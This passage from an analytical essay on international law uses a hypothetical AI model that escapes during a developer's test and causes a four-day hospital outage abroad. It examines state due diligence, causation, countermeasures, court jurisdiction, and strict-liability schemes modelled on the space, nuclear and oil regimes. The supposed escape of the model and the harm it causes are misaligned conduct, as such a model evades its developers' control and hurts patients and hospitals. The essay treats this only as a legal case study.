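| V must come close to certainty, a strict reading of the Bosnia test | 0 | 0 |
| V must show that the order would more likely than not have worked | 140 | 100 |
| V receives a share equal to the chance it lost | 84 | 60 |
| H must disprove causation, and does so only for day 1 | 140 | 100 |
| H must disprove causation, and cannot do so at all | 200 | 140 |

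On the same facts, V could receive full compensation or none. In the Bosnia case, the Court did not say what percentage would have been certain enough, so V could argue that 60 per cent satisfies the test. But the Court's language suggests it wanted more than a bare probability.

Compensating for a lost chance seems fairest here because it recognises the state's failure without assuming that action would certainly have prevented the harm. The Court has not adopted this method for a failure to prevent harm. It rejected the Congo's figure of 45 per cent, but only because that figure reflected how much territory was under Ugandan influence and had no basis in law or fact. A percentage based on evidence about shutdown orders would be easier to defend.

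The last column follows from Article 39 of the Articles on State Responsibility. A court must take into account any wilful or negligent conduct by the injured state, or by the person or entity for whom it claims, that contributed to the injury. The Article does not require a full deduction, so if the court thought H mainly at fault, it might deduct only half of the unpatched hospitals' losses and award V 120 million dollars instead of 100 million under the second approach. If the patch had come out the day before the outage, the hospitals would hardly have been negligent and the court should deduct nothing.

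V must also limit its losses once the outage begins. If it had working backups and left them switched off for two days, H would not have to pay for losses caused by the extra delay. If D had already paid some of the hospitals, V could not recover those losses from H.

#### The International Law Commission's new work

These uncertainties are now before the International Law Commission, which began to debate compensation in 2026. Its special rapporteur, Mārtiņš Paparinskis, issued a first report in March. *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation* (2026) compares the tests tribunals use. The ICJ asks for a sufficiently direct and certain link, while some investment tribunals have asked whether the loss was foreseeable or whether the state's conduct was its "proximate cause". The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission thought the choice of words often made no difference to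 the result.

The causation standard could make a difference to V. D's report made an attack on a hospital fairly easy to foresee, so a foreseeability standard would help V. H would prefer a directness standard, because D's decision to run the test came between H's inaction and the outage.

Oyarzábal wanted the Commission to explain how these factors fit together and what proof each one requires, instead of choosing a single label. He also disagreed with Paparinskis about separating causation from the duty the state breached, and he is right that the two belong together. A duty to warn exists so that other states can protect themselves, and it would give them little protection if the state that stayed silent could demand certainty about what they would have done with the warning.

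He also supported a safeguard against compensation so large that it would cripple a state. This could matter for AI because a model that escaped from a poor country might cause more damage than its government could pay for. In the Congo case, Uganda argued that an award should not exceed a state's means, but the Court left the point undecided because it thought Uganda could afford $325 million.

### Which states can complain

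V can claim because H owed it a duty and V suffered the injury. If several states were responsible, V could bring a claim against each separately. For example, it might claim against both H, where D has its headquarters, and the state where D ran the test. A court could then divide the responsibility between them.

A state that has suffered no loss can sometimes bring a claim too, because some obligations are owed to the international community as a whole. International lawyers call these obligations *erga omnes*. In 2025 the International Court of Justice held that states' duties to protect the climate are *erga omnes*, including the customary duty to prevent significant transboundary harm as it applies to the climate. It reasoned that all states have a common interest in shared parts of the environment such as the atmosphere and the high seas.

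A hospital network in V is not shared in this way, so a distant state probably could not bring a claim over the outage. It would have a better argument if D were planning to train a model that might cause human extinction, because every state has an interest in survival. But no court has recognised an *erga omnes* duty for AI.

Even when such a duty exists, a state that has not suffered injury cannot claim compensation for itself. It can ask the responsible state to stop the breach and promise not to repeat it. The Court added that such a state can also ask for reparation on behalf of the injured state, although Oyarzábal still considers it an open question whether one state can claim compensation for another.

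An order to end the breach, known as cessation, may be more useful to V than money. Where the breach is an omission, cessation requires the state to start doing what it neglected. For example, H might have to give an official the power to halt D's next test. Paying compensation would not release H from this duty, because a state must keep performing an obligation it has breached.

### Countermeasures

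If H refuses, V can respond with countermeasures, such as suspending obligations that it owes H. A 1978 arbitration arose after France stopped an American airline from operating a service through London to Paris and the United States prepared to suspend some French flights. The arbitrators held that the American response was not clearly disproportionate.

The Articles on State Responsibility limit countermeasures. V must first ask H to comply, and must normally announce its decision and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. The measures must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. Their purpose must be to make H comply, so V must end them once H has stopped the breach and made reparation.

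V might suspend an agreement that gives H's airlines landing rights. Disabling D's data centre would be much riskier, because D may also serve hospitals in other countries, and V has no right to break its obligations to those countries. V also acts at its own risk, because if a tribunal later finds that H was careful, V will have broken the law.

The effectiveness of countermeasures also depends on economic power. A large economy can put pressure on H, but a small state that suspends an agreement with the United States or China may hurt mainly itself. The Articles leave open whether states that have suffered no injury may take countermeasures to help.

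### Finding a court

The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented. They can agree to submit a particular dispute or accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance, in a treaty or by a general declaration. Bosnia could sue Serbia because the Genocide Convention gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes about genocide. The Congo obtained a judgment against Uganda, but the Court dismissed the Congo's case against Rwanda over the same war for lack of jurisdiction.

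Consent is a serious obstacle for claims about AI because the United States and China, which host most of the leading developers, do not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The United States accepted it in 1946 but withdrew its acceptance in 1985, after the Court ruled that it could hear Nicaragua's case about the contras. The People's Republic of China has never accepted it, and in 1972 disowned the earlier Nationalist government's acceptance. The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind is based, has accepted the Court's jurisdiction with reservations.

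A treaty clause might still give a court jurisdiction, but only over breaches that the treaty covers, and no treaty with such a clause deals with escaped AI models. V would have to base its case on something like an attack on its embassy, and the case would not cover the hospitals.

A state that wins its case might still not receive compensation. The UN Security Council can act when a state ignores an ICJ judgment, but its permanent members can veto any action. The United States used its veto in 1986 when Nicaragua sought the Council's support for the judgment in its favour, and Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991.

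An advisory opinion avoids part of this problem because the Court does not need any particular state's consent to give one. V could persuade the UN General Assembly to ask what international law requires of states that host AI developers. The Court's answer would not be binding or award V anything, but it could settle whether the duty of prevention covers AI, which would strengthen V's position in negotiations. V should keep the question general. If it asked about D's outage, H could object that V was using the General Assembly to bring a lawsuit that H had not consented to.

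The procedure is also slow. The General Assembly asked for the climate opinion on 29 March 2023 and the Court delivered it on 23 July 2025, almost 28 months later. If a question about AI took as long, D might have replaced its model several times before the Court answered.

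## When a careful state must still pay

A due diligence standard can leave victims uncompensated. If H enforced good rules and the model escaped anyway, H has broken no duty, so it owes V nothing for the 200 million dollars V's hospitals lost. The hospitals could sue D in H's courts, but they will lose there too if H's law requires proof of carelessness and D was careful.

Under strict liability, someone must pay for harm whether or not anyone was careless. In an earlier draft, the International Law Commission accepted that a lawful activity can create a duty to compensate, because the victim should not bear the entire loss. That leaves open whether the company or its state should pay.

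Walton argues that customary law already makes states liable in this way, and that a state commits a wrong only if it then refuses to pay. Governments have sometimes paid. In 1955 the United States agreed to compensate Japan for harm its nuclear tests had done to people and fisheries. In 1968 Switzerland accepted liability to Liechtenstein after an artillery unit fired shells across the border by mistake. But in both cases the state's own forces did the damage. Liberia's acceptance of liability in 1971, when a Liberian tanker ran aground off Japan, is closer to V's claim, though governments sometimes pay just to stay on good terms. Walton also cites the French lawyer Alain Pellet, who found no customary liability of this kind outside environmental law. V would be unwise to rely on custom and would need a treaty.

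### The Space Liability Convention

The model for such a treaty is the United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971), which states began to sign in March 1972. A "launching state" is absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if it took due care. When two states' satellites collide in orbit, a state pays only if it, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault.

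A state is a launching state if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. The territory criterion covers launches by private companies. If a company launched a rocket from H's coast and the rocket fell on a hospital in V, H would have to pay even if no official had taken part in the launch. An object can have several launching states, in which case V could claim the whole sum from any of them and leave them to divide the cost.

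Damage means death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. Compensation has no upper limit and must restore the victim to the condition it would have been in without the damage. The launching state can reduce its liability only by proving that the claimant state, or people it represents, contributed to the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. V would not have to go through H's courts first.

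Enforcement is weaker. If diplomacy doesn't settle the claim within a year, either state can ask for a three-member claims commission, but its award is binding only if both states have agreed that it will be. Otherwise the award is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith.

### Cosmos 954

On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over Canada. Radioactive debris fell on the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan, and some fragments were radioactive enough to kill. The Soviet government had not warned Canada. Canadian teams searched for and cleaned up the debris until October.

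The operation cost nearly 14 million Canadian dollars. Canada claimed only $6,041,174.70, according to the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). In *After the Fall*, Schwartz and Berlin (1982) explain that Canada left out staff and equipment costs it would have paid anyway. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million, just under half the claim and about a fifth of the full cost.

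Canada relied on the Space Liability Convention, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and what it called a general principle of law that absolute liability applies to high-risk activities. The general principle would help V most, because it could cover dangerous AI without a new treaty. But the settlement mentions none of these grounds and, as Schwartz and Berlin point out, does not expressly acknowledge liability. The settlement is therefore good evidence that a state will pay without a finding of fault, but not that the Soviet Union accepted Canada's general principle. The satellite also belonged to the Soviet state, so the case did not test the rule on private launches.

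Canada argued that radioactive debris had damaged property by making land unfit for use. It did not claim for any injured person. Under a similar treaty for AI, V could make the same argument about property for hospital computers that were physically intact but unusable for four days.

### Nuclear plants and oil tankers

For most other dangerous industries, states have preferred to make companies pay. The commentary to the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) gives the main reason, which is that someone who creates a high risk for profit should bear the cost if harm results. The nuclear and oil-pollution treaties therefore hold one party liable without proof of fault, usually require it to carry insurance, and cap what it must pay.

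Under the Paris Convention on nuclear accidents and its Brussels supplement, the plant's operator is liable for at least 700 million euros, and public funds bring total compensation up to 1.5 billion, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021). The *Universal Registration Document 2022* of EDF, the French electricity company, adds that the state where the plant stands pays the part between 700 million and 1.2 billion. The member states together cover the rest. A careful state may therefore have to pay here too, but only for losses above the operator's share.

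For oil spills, the shipowner pays first. From November 2003 the owner's maximum was 89.77 million special drawing rights (SDRs), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. Companies that receive oil contribute to an international fund, which raised the total to 203 million SDRs. No government has to pay merely because the tanker sailed from its port.

The caps make the risk easier to insure and keep useful industries in business, but the International Law Commission warned that a low cap could become "a licence to pollute". Two later agreements, on hazardous waste and on industrial accidents that pollute shared waters, would remove the cap for a careless operator, so victims of a very large accident would have a reason to prove carelessness.

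### The Commission's 2006 principles

The 2006 principles are a general model for dangerous activities that have no treaty of their own. They cover the same activities as the 2001 prevention articles, but are written on the assumption that the state took all the care it owed. If it did not, the victim state can still bring an ordinary claim for breach.

Under Principle 4, the state where the activity takes place should ensure that foreign victims receive prompt and adequate compensation. It should make the operator liable without proof of fault and require insurance or another financial guarantee. In some cases it should also require an industry fund, and if these measures are not enough, it should ensure that more money is available. The Commission added that the state "is not necessarily obliged to pay" the compensation itself. H could follow the principles by passing a law that made D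 liable and required it to carry insurance, without setting aside any public money for V.

This is a sensible scheme, but V could not enforce it. The principles are not binding, and the Commission did not try to establish which parts were already customary law. "Adequate" compensation can also be less than the full loss, as long as it is not arbitrary or grossly disproportionate. And the harm must come from the activity's physical consequences, so V would again have to argue that software has such consequences.

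### Two proposals for AI

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) compares how governments deal with vaccine injuries, financial crises, nuclear accidents and environmental damage, and discusses what would suit AI harm that crosses borders. Tran expects a workable system to need several layers, including strict liability, pooled funds and risk-sharing between states, but does not propose a particular institution.

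When many companies contribute to a product, it can be hard to decide which should be liable. A nuclear operator is usually a large firm in charge of one site. With AI, a start-up in a poor country might build a medical chatbot on a foreign developer's model, and making the start-up liable for everything would put the cost on the company least able to bear it. D's accident doesn't raise this problem, because D built the model and ran the test.

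Tran also doubts that governments should guarantee compensation for private AI. During the Covid-19 pandemic, international schemes paid people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault, and public support was easy to justify because mass vaccination benefited everyone. If taxpayers covered AI developers' losses, investors would keep the profits and have less reason to be careful. Tran sees a better case for public money where a government takes part in the risky work or benefits directly from it. Refusing a guarantee is fair to H's taxpayers, but if D cannot pay and H will not, the loss falls on V's taxpayers, who had even less to do with D.

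The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a 2026 model bill for American states, from a non-profit group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. It would bind developers, not governments. A developer that has used more than 10^26 calculations in a training run would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths, or substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
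- more than a billion dollars of property damage within twelve months;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

Under the bill, the developer could not defend itself by showing that the model had acted unexpectedly. Developers that contributed to the same model would be jointly liable, while companies that merely use it would be exempt. In the start-up case that Tran asks about, the claim would therefore go to the foreign developer. The bill does not cap damages, but it also does not require insurance.

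V's hospitals could probably sue if D ran its test in a state that had adopted the bill, because the bill covers models accessed from within that state. But they would probably lose, because the outage would not count as catastrophic unless enough patients died or fell seriously ill. Their loss of 200 million dollars is well below the billion-dollar threshold, and the bill's definition of critical infrastructure covers only systems vital to the United States or to the state that passed it, which excludes a hospital in V. The drafters could fix this by including foreign infrastructure in the definition.

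### Incentives, insurance and proof

Strict liability gives D a reason to take precautions that no court would have required. If a second barrier costs one million dollars and cuts the chance of a 200-million-dollar outage from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, it saves D two million in expected compensation. The Commission cautioned that this incentive may not always work. In particular, a company cannot lose more than it owns. If D is worth 20 billion dollars, it loses the same amount in a 20-billion-dollar disaster as in a 500-billion-dollar one, so liability is a poor substitute for safety rules where the danger is greatest.

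Making H liable gives the incentive to a government, which can inspect D and change the law. D might then become less careful, but H could prevent this by requiring D to reimburse it and carry insurance.

Insurance is harder to arrange for AI than for tankers. Insurers need to estimate how often accidents happen and what they cost, and they have little experience of escaped models. One fault can also affect several clients at once, as when one testing firm's mistake affected four developers in 2026. The nuclear industry's experience is mildly encouraging. The amount the British nuclear insurance pool could cover grew from about 200 million euros in 2004 to 1.2 billion by 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear insurers provide 'certainty' to support decarbonisation* (2021). But that growth took 17 years, and AI models change much faster.

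The argument about proof favours strict liability most clearly. The Commission thought it unfair to make victims prove carelessness in a complex technology whose workings the industry keeps secret, and V is in much the same position. V would still have to prove that D's model caused the outage. Canada could prove causation easily for Cosmos 954, because the Soviet Union had reported the launch to the United Nations and admitted that the debris was its own, and one fragment had Cyrillic letters on it. An intrusion by software may leave no such evidence, so a treaty for AI would also need to require developers to keep records of their tests and show them to victims.

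### Why states accepted liability for space

In 2006 the Commission found that states had accepted liability of their own "essentially in the case of outer space activities". One reason is probably that the American and Soviet governments carried out early space activity themselves (Perry 2026), so when they accepted absolute liability, they were mostly promising to pay for their own accidents. Launches were also few and hard to hide, and a satellite could fall on a country that had no space programme and had never agreed to the risk.

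AI resembles spaceflight in some ways, since a few states host the leading developers and an escaped model could do damage almost anywhere. But the developers are private, and a state that accepted absolute liability for them would become their unlimited insurer. The United States and China would have little reason to agree to this unless each feared the other's models more than it feared claims over its own. A narrower promise, to pay for accidents in tests that governments run themselves, would be closer to what states accepted for space and easier to defend to taxpayers.

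### The outage under each model

Suppose states had adopted equivalent rules for AI, H and D were both careful, and V's whole loss counts as damage. The table compares the original outage with one that costs 20 billion dollars, most of it property damage. It assumes exchange rates of 1.13 dollars per euro and 1.35 dollars per SDR.

| Model | $200 million outage | $20 billion outage |
|---|---|---|
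| Due diligence alone | H pays nothing | H pays nothing |
| Space | H pays $200 million | H pays $20 billion |
| Nuclear | D or its insurer pays $200 million | D, H and other member states pay about $1.7 billion |
| Oil pollution | D pays about $121 million and an industry fund $79 million | D and the fund pay about $274 million |
| 2006 principles | D's insurer pays, with a fund or other money if needed; the total may be less than the full loss | The same, with more need for extra money |
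| Model bill | D probably pays nothing under the bill | D pays until its assets run out |

The nuclear and oil models would cover all the losses from the original outage, but less than a tenth of those from the larger one. The space model would cover everything in principle, but V might have to settle for less. If V received the same proportion as Canada did, it would get about 99 million dollars of its 200 million.

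V would be better off if D's insurance paid for ordinary accidents, an industry fund paid for larger ones, and H paid for whatever remained. The hospitals would then have insured money to claim against, and H would have a financial reason to worry about disasters too large for D to pay for. H's share would be the hardest part to negotiate because it would have no limit.
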